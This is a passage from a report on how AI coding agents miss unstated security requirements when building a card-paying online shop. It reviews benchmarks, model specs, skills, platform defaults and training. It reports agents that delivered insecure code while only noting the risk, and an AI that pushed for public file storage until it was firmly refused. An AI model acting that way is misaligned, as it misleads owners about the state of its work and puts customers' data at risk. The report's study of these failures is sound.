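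This can't explain everything, since LSCBench also uses existing projects and its one-sentence reminder worked well. Newer models may make better use of a reminder. GPT-5.6-Sol is much more recent than Claude 4 Sonnet, and the models in *Broken by Default* are older still. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved, although it was in the same group of recent models as the three that improved.

The studies also measure different things. Andročec's scan results improved with every setting that the agent corrected, while an LSCBench program had to resist an attack on one particular flaw. An agent could greatly improve a website's scan results by fixing ten minor settings and still let customers read each other's orders.

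The results on detail are the hardest to reconcile, because detail helped in Andročec's experiments but did harm in the replay of past flaws. The most likely reason is that the kinds of detail differed. Andročec's list specified what to protect and named standard methods, whereas the detailed requests in the replay described how to build a feature. But no study has tested both kinds on the same tasks with the same model. None of the eight conditions in the replay prevented all the flaws, so Deng and colleagues advise treating the finished applications as prototypes.

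### Say what must happen and leave the method open

Infinum advises anyone who requests a file upload to specify the permitted file extensions, the type checks and the size limits, but Deng and colleagues warn users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand. Infinum's advice suits a security tester, who knows why each check matters and what happens without it. A shop owner who copies the same terms from a website can't tell whether the list is complete, and the agent may treat it as complete.

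The owner does know what must never happen in the shop, and can usually say so without choosing a method:

| A method the owner may not understand | A result or limit the owner can state |
|---|---|
| "Encrypt the card numbers in the database." | "Card numbers must never reach our server." |
| "Put the order number in the web address." | "Customers can see only their own orders." |
| "Check the file type when someone uploads a photo." | "Only staff can upload files, and only pictures." |
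| "Hide the secret key with a code before publishing it." | "Nobody outside the business can find the secret key." |

An agent can follow each instruction on the left exactly and still build an unsafe site. For example, an order number in the web address is harmless if the server checks who is asking, but the instruction doesn't mention that check. The statements on the right give the agent a goal and the owner something to test.

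Technical words are fine when the owner understands them. "Use the payment gateway's own checkout page" specifies a method, but the owner can understand the reason for it and check whether the browser moves to the gateway's site. A programmer can reasonably give more specific instructions. Andročec recommends naming the packages an agent should use, because the agents' own choices led to most of the serious warnings. That advice is of little use to somebody who can't tell a safe package from an unsafe one.

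### Three versions of the card request

The following requests are illustrations. Nobody has tested them, and they suit a small shop that sells physical goods. The original line was:

> Build me a website where customers can pay by credit card.

It says what the site must do and leaves every security decision to the agent. The owner can improve it in a few seconds:

> Build me a website where customers can pay by credit card. It must be secure and ready for production.

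With a recent model, this should reduce common flaws, judging by LSCBench and the replay of past flaws. The agent is less likely to build a pretend checkout and more likely to handle text from customers safely. But the request still doesn't specify who may see an order, what the shop may keep about its customers, or where the card number may go, so an encrypted database of card numbers might pass as secure.

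A specification of about one page can settle those questions:

> Build an online shop for my candle business. It will be open to the public and take real payments, so it must be secure and ready for production, including in ways I haven't listed.
>
> What it does
> - Customers choose candles, pay by card and get an email confirmation.
> - Staff can change products and prices, see orders and mark them as sent.
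>
> What it keeps
> - For each order: name, email, delivery address, products, price and the payment gateway's reference number. Keep nothing else about customers.
>
> Who can do what
> - Customers buy without an account and can see only their own order, through a link in their email.
> - My two employees and I each have our own login. Only we can see all orders or change anything in the shop.
> - Anything I haven't allowed here is forbidden.
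>
> Payments
> - Customers enter card details only on the payment gateway's own checkout page.
> - Card numbers and security codes must never reach our server, even temporarily.
> - Prices come from our product list, never from the customer's browser.
> - Create the order before taking the money. Mark it as paid only after our server has confirmed the payment with the gateway.
> - Nobody outside the business can find the gateway's secret key.
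>
> Not part of this job
> - Customer accounts, saved cards, subscriptions, discount codes, customer uploads, and advertising or chat scripts.
> - Refunds, which I will make on the gateway's website.
>
> The job is done when
> - A test purchase creates one paid order, and the test card's number appears nowhere in our database, logs or backups.
> - Changing an order link never shows somebody else's order.
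> - A visitor who isn't logged in can't use any staff function, even by sending requests directly to the server.
> - Changing the price in the browser doesn't change the charge, and the shop refuses an order for a negative number of candles.
> - Leaving the checkout page without paying, or sending a false payment message, leaves the order unpaid.
> - I have a list of everything unfinished, everything I must do before opening, and who must install updates afterwards.

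#### Data and permissions

The opening sentences repeat the general reminder and make it hard to justify a demonstration version. The owner can't list every possible flaw. The page doesn't mention, for example, gift messages that run as programs or text that becomes a command in a spreadsheet. The reminder is meant to cover well-known dangers like these, which an agent may be able to prevent without knowing more about the business.

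The list of data the site may collect covers the decisions that the reminder in LSCBench failed to improve. If the agent is about to add a date of birth or a copy of the customer's browser history, it can check whether the list allows it. A short list also limits the damage from a leak.

Under these permissions, a customer can no longer read a stranger's order by changing 1041 to 1042. The design of the email link is left to the agent, which might use a long random code that nobody can guess or require further proof. The acceptance test applies to either. The rule that everything else is forbidden covers pages the owner didn't think of, such as an order export or a sales dashboard like the one that exposed Jerry's Store.

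#### Payments and features left out

Both card rules are necessary. Banning card numbers from the server rules out even a form that only passes them to the gateway, and the ban also covers logs and backups. Requiring the gateway's own page also rules out card fields built by the agent, which would mean the shop has to complete a longer PCI DSS questionnaire.

The other payment rules cover problems that a gateway doesn't prevent: prices changed in the browser, payments without a matching order, unpaid orders marked as paid, and secret keys stored in public places.

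Leaving features out may be the easiest protection to include in the request. Without customer accounts, the shop has no customer passwords to lose, and the agent has been told not to build logins like those added without being requested in Andročec's experiment. Without a refund button, customers can't misuse the web request behind it. Keeping out advertising and chat scripts removes one way for outsiders to change the checkout button. If the owner later wants saved cards, that should be a new request with its own rules.

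#### Acceptance tests

The specification ends with acceptance tests, which are checks agreed before the work starts that the result must pass to count as done. Most describe misuse rather than ordinary purchases. The tests matter even if every other rule is clear, because agents sometimes fail to follow clear instructions, as Tenzai and Privacy International found.

A later section explains how to run these tests. The reason to include them in the request is to make security part of what the agent must finish. An agent like Kimi-K3, which tested its import feature thoroughly but never with a malicious file, would at least have to try a false payment message before it could call the candle shop complete.

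The final list is for work that the agent can't do or has put off. The audit of live applications found flaws caused by both. If the owner must replace a temporary password before the site opens, they are less likely to miss that instruction on a list they asked for.

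## When the agent should ask, choose or stop

The one-page specification suits an owner who already knows what can go wrong. The owner who typed one sentence didn't know that a shop can take cards without receiving the card numbers, so they could hardly have asked for that. The agent has to handle the requirements the owner didn't know to state, and it can follow one of four policies.

### Four policies for the card request

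An agent that follows only the words of the request builds a site where customers can pay by card and treats any way of doing so as acceptable. A form that saves card numbers to the shop's database and a payment gateway's page both satisfy the request, so the agent can choose whichever works sooner. The owner gets a shop quickly without answering any questions, but the customers bear most of the risk because nobody has considered where their card numbers go.

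Another policy is to choose the safe option and explain it. The agent sends customers to a gateway's page and tells the owner, "Customers will type their card details on the gateway's site, so your shop never holds them. You need to open an account before you can take real payments." The owner benefits without having heard of PCI DSS. But the agent has chosen the owner's payment company, and it may have misjudged what the business needs. For example, a booking agency that has to pass guests' card details to hotels couldn't do so with this site.

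Before it starts building, an agent might ask, "Should I store card numbers in your database or use a payment gateway?" An owner who has never heard of a gateway may well pick the database because it sounds simpler. "Do you want returning customers to pay without retyping their card?" is a better question, because the owner knows the answer and a gateway can handle either one. Each question still delays the shop, and an owner who gets 20 of them will probably start agreeing to everything.

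The most cautious policy is for the agent to decline to finish until somebody resolves the risk. It builds the product pages and the basket, accepts test cards, and leaves real payments switched off until the owner has connected a payment gateway. No customer's card is at risk, but the owner has a shop that can't take payments and may switch to a less careful tool. If the agent also stops over trivial risks, the owner will learn to tell it to carry on regardless.

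### Whether agents notice that something is missing

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents do this, using 500 reports of problems in public Python projects. An AI model shortened each report, removing details such as error messages, and the agents could question a simulated user who had the full version. The agents almost never asked questions without explicit instructions to do so.

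The researchers then mixed full reports with shortened ones. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask questions on 44% of the shortened reports. When it was told that questions were critical to success, that fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on just 3% of the full reports. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even with the stronger instruction, while Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every report, complete or not.

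Those models are old now, but newer ones also did badly on a harder test. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 tasks, half software changes and half database queries. In each task, they removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential facts. Four models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks within three attempts when given all the facts. They solved 1% to 9% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask.

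The drop looks so steep partly because an agent had to close every gap in a task to pass. An agent with an independent one-in-three chance of closing each gap would close all four in about 1% of tasks. The share of gaps closed is therefore more informative, and it ranged from 24% to 36% on the software tasks. The agents could ask the user questions in the test, and they can also do so in the products people use. Claude Code has a tool for this, and Codex and Cursor have interactive modes.

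Some gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 uncovered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could read only the task description. If an agent asks the candle shop's owner all its questions at the start, it may not ask which staff are allowed to see addresses, because that question may not come up until it builds the order page.

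Missing security requirements are probably harder to notice than the missing facts in these tests. An agent that lacks a file name or a number eventually gets stuck, but no error appears if it never considers who may open an order. *SecureVibe* (2026), a study of how to train agents to write safer code, compared records of agents' work and found that the insecure agent was less likely to plan, write code or test for security requirements that the task left implicit.

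### How much the answers help

Questions help when the person answering knows what they want. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required models to ask questions, every model solved more of the shortened reports. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the shop owner's situation. Its 100 tasks were based on real software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client without limit. It then built the software without further help, and succeeded only if the result passed every test. For two of the models, the researchers also ran the tasks without questions and with the complete requirements.

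| What the agent had to work from | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request | 6% | 5% |
| The request and the client's answers | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

Some of the gain probably comes from the tests, which run each program in a fixed way and expect its output in a fixed form. An agent that guesses either one wrong is likely to fail even if its software is otherwise good. Li and colleagues also instructed the agents to ask about such details, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have asked without being told to.

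Even after the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly in about 3% to 6% of cases. An owner could catch some of these mistakes by having the agent repeat the requirements in plain words before it builds anything.

Li and colleagues examined the original conversations between Upwork clients and freelancers for requirements missing from the first request. On average, 69% of these requirements came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so early questions would catch most of them. The rest came up later, after an agent in this test would have stopped asking.

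Le, Le-Anh and colleagues (2026, *Interactive Prompting Assistant*) tried asking even sooner, while the person is still typing the request. In their example, someone describing an online checkout lists the payment methods, and the assistant asks, "What should happen if payment fails or is not confirmed?" They tested the assistant on 100 of HiL-Bench's software tasks, with AI models playing the people who write the requests. The share of gaps the writers dealt with was 4.5 to 13 percentage points higher than when questions came only after the request was complete. The assistant was better at reminding writers of what they had left out than at getting them to fix an ambiguity or a contradiction.

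A reminder can't help someone who never knew the answer. In all these studies, the simulated person had the missing facts, and Li and colleagues had a second AI check the simulated client's replies for accuracy. The candle shop's owner doesn't know where card numbers should go. Researchers could simulate such an owner by telling the client about the shop's products, staff and delivery area, and having it answer "whatever is easiest" to any technical question.

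Until somebody does that, the best guide is what made questions useful in existing studies. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V2 wasted turns on technical questions that the user often couldn't answer. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first, then asked roughly four questions, mostly about how the software should behave. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which gaps an agent should ask about in software tasks when it can't ask about all of them, and reports that earlier research gives limited guidance on this.

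### Risks the agent saw and left in place

An agent may notice a danger and still not remove it. When Deng and colleagues replayed past flaws in the experiment described in the previous section, the flaw returned in 434 of 1,680 runs. They read the records of those runs and found that in 90 of them (20.7%), the agent had explicitly acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, comment or recommendation instead of a repair.

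The count includes only runs that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often agents fix the risks they recognize. It also leaves out agents that recognized a risk without writing about it. But in these 90 runs the agent had already recognized what was wrong, so failing to recognize risks wasn't the whole problem.

A warning passes the problem to the owner, who usually can't solve it, though a programmer could. Suppose the agent ends a long message with "Note: webhook signature verification is disabled. Enable before production." The owner would have to find out that a webhook is the gateway's notification to the shop, and then work out that a stranger can now get candles without paying. The shop works and the test order has arrived, so the owner has little reason to investigate. If the warning is a comment in the code, the owner will never see it.

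Repetition makes warnings weaker still. Jha et al. argue that permission prompts, in which an agent asks the user to approve an action, protect people only if they understand them, and that users can get into the habit of approving everything. Deng and colleagues advise users to take security warnings seriously instead of approving at once. That is good advice, but an owner who has clicked through ten harmless messages has no way to tell that the next one is about the order list.

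The agent could instead write, "At the moment anyone can get an order marked as paid without paying. Shall I fix that before you open?" The owner would understand this, but the answer is obvious, so the agent should make the repair without asking. Deng and colleagues recommend that an unresolved risk block the agent from finishing. The harness, which is the software around the model, should enforce that block.

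### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. In it, Askell and Carlsmith say Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally" and respect what they call background desiderata, which are standards the user hasn't stated and might not mention even if asked about their goals. Their example is that a user probably doesn't want Claude to switch to a different programming language. Keeping card numbers out of a candle shop's database is at least as good an example.

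Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but that excessive warnings and needless questions on simple tasks make it annoying. They also say Claude should point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily fix them. This works well for a programmer, who may have reasons for leaving the other code alone, but it gives the shop owner another warning they can't use. The advice also doesn't cover bugs that an agent writes itself while building a shop from scratch.

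If the owner insists on storing card numbers, the constitution gives no clear answer. Claude may voice its concerns, but should respect the owner's decisions about "things within their own life and purview". Customers' card numbers arguably lie outside that purview. Askell and Carlsmith also don't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request, but the potential harm from a small shop's card database may not be severe enough.

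OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They should use good judgment when the instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version also asks models to account for foreseeable consequences, consider the people their work affects, and follow relevant professional norms. Not storing card numbers without a good reason is surely such a norm among web developers.

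The revision may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it similar to the old version and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with difficult cases. In the tests described earlier, models from both companies left serious flaws in their code. The documents show that both companies accept serving unstated needs as a goal, but are weak evidence of what an agent will do with a one-line request.

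### Schneier's proposed measure

*Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (Schneier and Raghavan, July 2026) proposes a score for the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. The name combines the genie of folklore, who grants wishes without caring whether they are wise, with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

One test is whether the system did what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. An AI can fail by following the words of a request in a way the user never intended, such as providing a coffee plantation when someone wants a coffee. It can also deliver the right result but harm others along the way, such as by hacking an airline to book a seat. An online shop that stores card numbers has elements of both problems, because it takes payments as requested but puts its customers at risk.

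Schneier and Raghavan propose a benchmark, not yet built, in which each task includes a tempting shortcut that a reasonable person would reject. The agent would have real tools in an isolated copy of a real system. Testers would run the same model in several harnesses, weight each failure by the harm it would cause, and score the agent on its worst behavior. They would also check that it did the job, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing every task or asking the user too many questions. Such a benchmark could compare the four policies fairly, since it would count both stolen cards and unfinished shops.

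The measure's weak point is that it depends on who counts as a reasonable person. A reasonable web developer would object at once to a database of card numbers, but a reasonable candle seller may see nothing wrong with it. The judges will catch the mistake only if they know what a competent developer knows.

### Who owes the missing requirement

Schneier and Raghavan suggest holding users accountable for the plain intent of what they asked. If the AI violates the reasonable meaning of an instruction, they argue, the misbehavior is the AI's, not the user's. Chris Heinz, a reader, strongly disagreed in a comment on their essay: "The human is where the buck stops." Heinz compared the user to a construction company that builds a bridge with steel it knows to be unreliable.

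There is a good case for holding the user responsible. The user chose the tool, keeps the profits and is the only one who knows the business. Merchants already remain responsible under PCI DSS when they hand payments to a gateway. Users would also have little reason to learn what running a shop involves if their only duty were to write a one-sentence request. But Heinz's comparison fits a professional developer who uses an agent for a client much better than it fits the candle seller, who is more like the town that ordered the bridge.

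The argument for holding the agent's maker responsible starts with what Deng and colleagues call a "responsibility misalignment", in which the agent does most of the design while many agents leave security review and maintenance to users who can't judge either. The maker employs people who understand card payments, and correcting one default protects every later customer. But the same model builds school projects and throwaway demonstrations, and it can't always tell which it is working on. A maker that had to answer for every unstated need might produce an agent that constantly asks questions and refuses requests.

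The company that hosts the finished site may also provide the agent, as Lovable does, or it may be a separate company. The host sets the database's default rules and runs the "Publish" button, so it can tell when a private site becomes public. It could refuse to publish until somebody has confirmed who may read each table. But it can't tell what the data is for, so an automatic check may confuse a product list, which everyone should be able to read, with a customer list, which almost no one should. The owner can also move the code to a host that checks nothing.

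Much of the disagreement goes away if each party is responsible for the requirements it is best placed to supply. Only the owner can decide whether both employees may see customers' addresses. Any competent web developer knows that a candle shop shouldn't store card numbers, so the agent's maker should supply that rule without being asked. The platform can most easily check the settings at publication. Terms of service like Lovable's leave nearly all of this to the user, but they determine who bears the loss under the contract, not who could most easily have prevented it.

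### A suggested rule for when to ask

One untested suggestion is that when the agent finds a gap in the instructions, it should consider how much harm a wrong choice could do, how easy that choice would be to undo, and whether a safe default exists. A safe default is an option that suits nearly every user and puts nobody at risk.

| The gap | What the agent does | Example from the candle shop |
|---|---|---|
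| Little harm, and easy to change | Chooses and carries on | The color of a button |
| Serious harm, but a safe default exists | Uses the default and explains its effect in a sentence | Customers enter cards on the gateway's page |
| The answer depends on the business and would be costly to change | Asks before building, and recommends an answer | Whether customers need accounts |
| Serious, irreversible harm, and no safe default that the owner accepts | Finishes the rest and leaves this part switched off | The owner insists on storing card numbers |

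Before the shop opens, while it takes only test cards, the owner can undo almost any mistake, but nobody can undo the theft of real card numbers. The agent can therefore usually keep building and stop just before the step that exposes real customers. It should ask earlier about choices that affect the basic structure, such as customer accounts. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) notes that when agents build software from scratch, missing requirements can affect its architecture and the components it relies on.

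Before it leaves anything switched off, the agent should try to work out what the owner actually wants. An owner who insists on storing card numbers probably wants saved cards, which payment tokens can provide. If a booking agency really needs the numbers, the agent could leave card storage off until someone qualified has taken on the full PCI DSS duties.

The rule depends on the agent judging harm correctly, and the 90 runs show that even a correct judgment may not change anything. An owner can at least ask for the behavior in the request: "If I haven't decided something, choose the safest option and tell me what it means for my customers. Ask me only about how my business works. Don't take real payments while you know of a serious risk that you haven't fixed."

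## Standing rules, tool defaults and training

An owner who ends one request with that paragraph has to remember to include it in the next, perhaps a month later, when they ask for a packing list. Someone can instead supply the requirement once. The owner can write it in a file that the agent reads every session, the payment gateway can include it in published guidance for agents, the platform can build it into the default settings, or the model's developer can train the model to follow it. Each option requires less work from the owner than the one before, but the people responsible for it know less about the candle shop.

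### Instruction files and security skills

An instruction file holds standing rules in ordinary language, and the harness passes it to the model at the start of every session. Claude Code looks for a file named CLAUDE.md. Replit keeps such rules in its workspace settings, and its agent follows them in every project, according to Replit's *What's new* (2026). The candle shop's owner could copy the permissions and the data list from the one-page specification into those settings. When the owner later asked for a packing list, the agent would again have the rule about customers' addresses.

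A bad standing rule also applies in every session. The project that published its secret key encoded with a Caesar cipher got that method from its CLAUDE.md.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one type of job. According to *Agent Skills* (Cano Gabarda, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and many other agents now use it. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when a task calls for it. As Zavodchik explains, this saves space in the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. But the agent has to recognize that the skill applies, and it might not treat "a page where I can see this week's sales" as a security task.

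#### One skill's rules on card data

In their replay of past flaws, Deng and colleagues tested a security skill by the programmer Addy Osmani. Osmani, in *security-and-hardening*, recommends it for work on user input, logins, data storage and outside services, and a card shop has all four. The current text, which Tessl's *Security and Hardening* reproduces, has the agent start by listing what is worth stealing and how somebody might misuse each feature. It then sorts its rules into three groups:

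- Always: for example, check all outside input and protect stored passwords.
- Only with a human's approval: for example, store a new kind of sensitive data, such as payment information, or connect a new outside service.
- Never: for example, log full card numbers or put secret keys in the code.

These rules suit a programmer better than the candle seller. They ban card numbers from the logs but allow payment information in the database if a human approves. A programmer would probably refuse, but the seller may well agree when asked "May I store payment information?", because it sounds like part of taking payments. Connecting a payment gateway also needs approval, so the safe design and the dangerous one each require one question. However, the skill advises against holding personal data without a purpose, which might lead a careful agent to choose the gateway anyway.

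A small shop could add a stricter rule to its instruction file. This one is an illustration that nobody has tested:

> Customers enter card details only on the payment gateway's page. Never receive, store or log a card number or security code, even briefly or for a test. If a feature seems to need one, use the gateway's payment token. If a token won't work, leave the feature out and tell me why.

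This rule gives the agent a safe alternative, and there is no approval for the owner to give by mistake.

#### What the skill changed

Osmani's skill cut the rate at which old flaws returned from 25.7% to 11.9%, but the effect depended on how the flaw first arose.

| Failure mode | Flaw returned without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 16 of 66 runs | 6 of 66 |
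| Demo-oriented design | 13 of 42 | 5 of 42 |
| Function-fix side effects | 13 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
| Incomplete change propagation | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Forgotten obligations | 6 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| Insecure instructions | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| User-dependent security | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The skill made no difference to forgotten obligations, such as a password check that the agent puts off and never adds. Deng and colleagues suggest that reusable checks catch inconsistent protection more readily than postponed work. That makes sense, because a general list of rules can't include what an agent has postponed on a particular project. The phrase "ready for production" cut the figure to 3 of 21. Those 21 runs cover only seven flaws, so both results are uncertain, and nobody tested the phrase and the skill together.

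Osmani argues in *Agent Skills* that agents skip careful steps "for the same reason any junior would", which is that nobody sees those steps and the reward is for finishing the task. Listing the steps in a skill doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow them.

In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe taking over a video tool that a marketing colleague at the consultancy Thoughtworks had built with AI. The AI recommended making the file storage public. When they objected, it replied that every company does this, and it offered a private alternative only after they firmly refused. They now load a file of security rules into every session. Because a model can ignore instructions, they treat the file as guidance and add automatic checks that stop unsafe code from going live. They don't report how much the file helped.

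### Instructions from payment gateways

Payment companies now write skills for agents, so the shop owner doesn't have to know how card payments go wrong. Stripe's *Skills for agents* recommends installing its skills through a plugin, which also keeps them up to date. Manually installed copies have to be updated by hand. The setup takes only a couple of typed commands, which is easy for a programmer, but a shop owner is unlikely to think of doing it.

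Stripe's main skill addresses several problems from the section on card data. The version in Tessl's *stripe-best-practices* directs agents to use Checkout Sessions for one-time payments instead of PaymentIntents, which Stripe's Michelle Bu said agents use by default. It also has the shop wait for Stripe's notification before fulfilling an order, including when a payment succeeds later. The skill recommends a restricted key, whose limited permissions reduce what a thief could do with it. An earlier copy, *Best practices for building Stripe integrations*, also tells agents to warn users who want card numbers to pass through their own server that they might have to prove PCI compliance first.

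Tessl reports that agents' average score was 1.35 times as high with Stripe's skill, but it used only three test scenarios. Paddle (2026), a payment company, ran a larger test in July, giving 17 models ten jobs such as building a checkout or changing a subscription. Each model worked without help, then with Paddle's skills, then with a connection to Paddle's searchable documentation. Automatic tests scored the code on whether it worked and used Paddle's system correctly.

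The skills raised the pass rate by 8% on average, and the documentation raised it by 4%. Most of the benefit went to cheaper models, whose average rose from 82% to 99%. The leading models, including Claude Fable 5, rose only from 97% to 99%. An owner using a top model would gain little on these tasks, except perhaps where Paddle has changed something since the model was trained.

These scores are much higher than those in the security benchmarks because they measure something easier. Paddle doesn't describe testing the finished code with attacks. Each score is the share of criteria the code meets, so a checkout could meet nine out of ten and still let people take goods without paying. Paddle also wrote the jobs, the skills and the tests, so its skills may fit its tests unusually well.

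Stripe and Paddle also have a commercial interest in what agents build. Stripe's skill recommends Stripe Tax for sales tax, and a shop can't rely on it to list cheaper competitors. A gateway's skill also won't settle which employees may see customers' addresses or whether the shop gives refunds on used candles.

### Defaults that platforms set

A platform can protect people who never install anything by changing its defaults. Supabase, whose databases Lovable applications can use, has removed part of the danger behind the Lovable leak of 2025. Supabase used to make every new table reachable over the web by default. Its *Breaking Change* (2026) announced that from May 30, tables in new projects would stay closed until somebody opened them. Supabase told customers that existing projects would follow on October 30.

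The change covers only one of two controls. Supabase's *Securing your API* explains that a grant determines whether a type of user can reach a table. An open table still needs row-level security. The candle shop can't work until the agent opens some tables, and when a grant is missing, the error message includes the exact command that adds it. An agent trying only to clear the error could run that command on the orders table, forget the row-level rule, and expose every order. The new default still helps, because forgetting to protect a table no longer exposes it unless the agent has also opened it.

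Platforms can also keep secret keys out of the code. Lovable collects the owner's Stripe key through a form and stores it on the server, so the key never appears in the chat or the application's code. If the owner pastes another service's key into the chat, Lovable detects it and helps move it to protected storage. Lovable also blocks publicly accessible file storage by default on every plan, which would have prevented the mistake Thoughtworks caught.

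On paid plans, Lovable creates a Stripe or Paddle account when the site owner asks for payments. The owner sees a working checkout right away, so they have less reason to let the agent build its own card form. The preview accepts only test cards, and the live checkout doesn't work until the owner completes the provider's remaining steps. For a shop that sells physical goods, Lovable suggests the online shop platform Shopify, though it also allows Stripe.

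#### Refusing to publish

Deng and colleagues recommend a block on unresolved risks, and the "Publish" button is a natural place to enforce it. Few owners get this protection automatically. Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* describes an option, available on every plan, to block publication over critical findings. It is off by default except in new workspaces for large companies, though Lovable recommends that everyone turn it on. Replit's *Project Security Center* describes a similar setting. Sticklight, a smaller builder, never blocks publication, according to its *Security scanner*.

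| Service | What happens when a scan finds a critical problem |
|---|---|
| Lovable, block off | The owner sees the finding and can publish anyway. |
| Lovable, block on | Publication stops until somebody fixes or ignores the finding. |
| Replit, block off | Publication goes ahead, and the finding stays available for review. |
| Replit, block on | Publication stops until somebody resolves or dismisses the finding. |
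| Sticklight | The owner sees a warning and a "Publish anyway" button. |

Even with the block on, an owner who doesn't understand a finding can dismiss it and publish. Being able to dismiss findings is useful to a programmer who recognizes a false alarm. A better version for the candle seller might allow fixes freely but require a reason or a second person's approval to dismiss a finding about customer data.

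By default, Replit also blocks the installation of packages it has identified as malicious. Its Auto-Protect feature has the agent prepare repairs when someone discovers a flaw in a package the site uses. That would help settle who installs updates a year from now, but the feature is off by default, and the owner still has to apply each repair and republish the site.

### Training an agent to look for hidden requirements

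Training the model could help even people who never open the settings page. The most detailed recent attempt is *SecureVibe*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, two other universities and Microsoft.

#### What the insecure agent skipped

The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a much weaker model, on SusVibes tasks where both wrote working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan for the hidden danger or test for it, and tended to stop once the feature worked.

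They also looked at 166 working solutions, all by GPT-5.6 Sol. Its code was more often secure when it had planned for, coded against or tested for the specific danger in the task. Security tests of any kind had a slight negative correlation with secure code (−0.19). Harder tasks may prompt more testing, so the correlation doesn't show that tests do harm. But an agent's long list of security checks may impress an owner and still miss the flaw that matters.

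#### The supervised stage

The researchers then tried to teach Qwen the missing habits. They had another model, MiniMax M2.7, attempt 240 tasks 20 times each, and kept its successful work as examples for Qwen to imitate. The examples covered four jobs:

- building a feature from an ordinary description;
- building it with a warning about the type of flaw to avoid;
- reading a description and predicting which flaws are likely;
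- writing a test that a vulnerable version fails and a safe version passes.

For the candle shop, prediction would mean realizing that customers might open each other's orders, and testing would mean writing a test that tries to do so. Only 205 of the 1,648 examples taught prediction or testing. To find out whether those 205 examples mattered, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen on a set of similar size without them.

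#### The reinforcement stage

Next, Qwen attempted tasks by itself, several times each, and automatic tests scored the results. Code that worked and was secure scored 1 point, working but insecure code scored 0.5, and code that didn't work scored −0.5. Missing or unusable submissions scored even lower.

Training then compared each attempt with the others at the same task, using this formula:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

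A positive advantage makes that kind of attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The average is 0.375, so even the two insecure programs, which scored 0.5, are above it and become slightly more likely. Once the model improves and the scores are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 0.75, so the insecure programs fall below it and become less likely. If all four score 0.5, the model learns nothing about security, so the researchers discarded such groups.

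That is a problem when the model almost never writes secure code, so the researchers tried using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher received hints about the flaw, including concrete attacks, and the student learned to match the teacher's choices without the hints. Naming only the type of flaw barely helped, as in the earlier SusVibes experiment, while describing an actual attack helped much more. The researchers concluded that the hard part is working out how a known type of flaw specifically threatens the code at hand.

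#### Results

The table gives the results on 420 tasks that involve building the server side of a web application from scratch.

| Version of Qwen | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 33.7% | 18.5% |
| Examples without prediction or testing | 43.4% | 24.1% |
| Examples of all four jobs | 47.7% | 32.2% |
| All four jobs, then rewards | 51.0% | 33.9% |
| All four jobs, then hints | 46.8% | 32.9% |

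The examples of prediction and testing seem to have made a real difference, although they were a small part of the set. Much of the overall gain came from more programs working at all. Among working programs, the secure share rose from about 55% to two-thirds, so a third of them were still vulnerable.

The last two rows may overstate the method's benefit. *SecureVibe* describes these tasks as held out from training, but its appendix assigns 420 tasks from the same benchmark to the reward and hint training, so training may have included some of them. On 100 tasks in existing projects, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 13.3% to at most 15.3%.

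Results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the habits carried over. On 78 SusVibes tasks involving types of flaw absent from the training, training with hints raised the share of solutions that were both working and secure from 7.7% to 19.2%. On 140 such tasks from BaxBench, training with rewards raised it from 10.7% to 17.9%. Qwen also got better at ordinary programming after the security training.

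Nobody has shown that the same training method would help a leading commercial agent, which already plans and tests more than Qwen does. Even if it did, training can teach only rules that hold for most software. One candle shop may want its packers to see customers' phone numbers so they can call about deliveries, while another may not. A reward can't teach the model which of these a particular shop wants, but it could teach the model to ask.

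### When a default does not cover the shop

General protections may make an owner less careful about the rules that only the owner can supply. Suppose the candle shop's checkout takes its prices from the customer's browser. Lovable's automatic checks cover database rules, outdated packages and tools left open to AI assistants, but not the application's own code. Its advanced checks scan the code and have a category for payments, but they usually run only when somebody starts them. The publication block uses the latest results and doesn't require a new advanced check. An owner who has turned on the block could therefore publish the shop without any warning about its prices.

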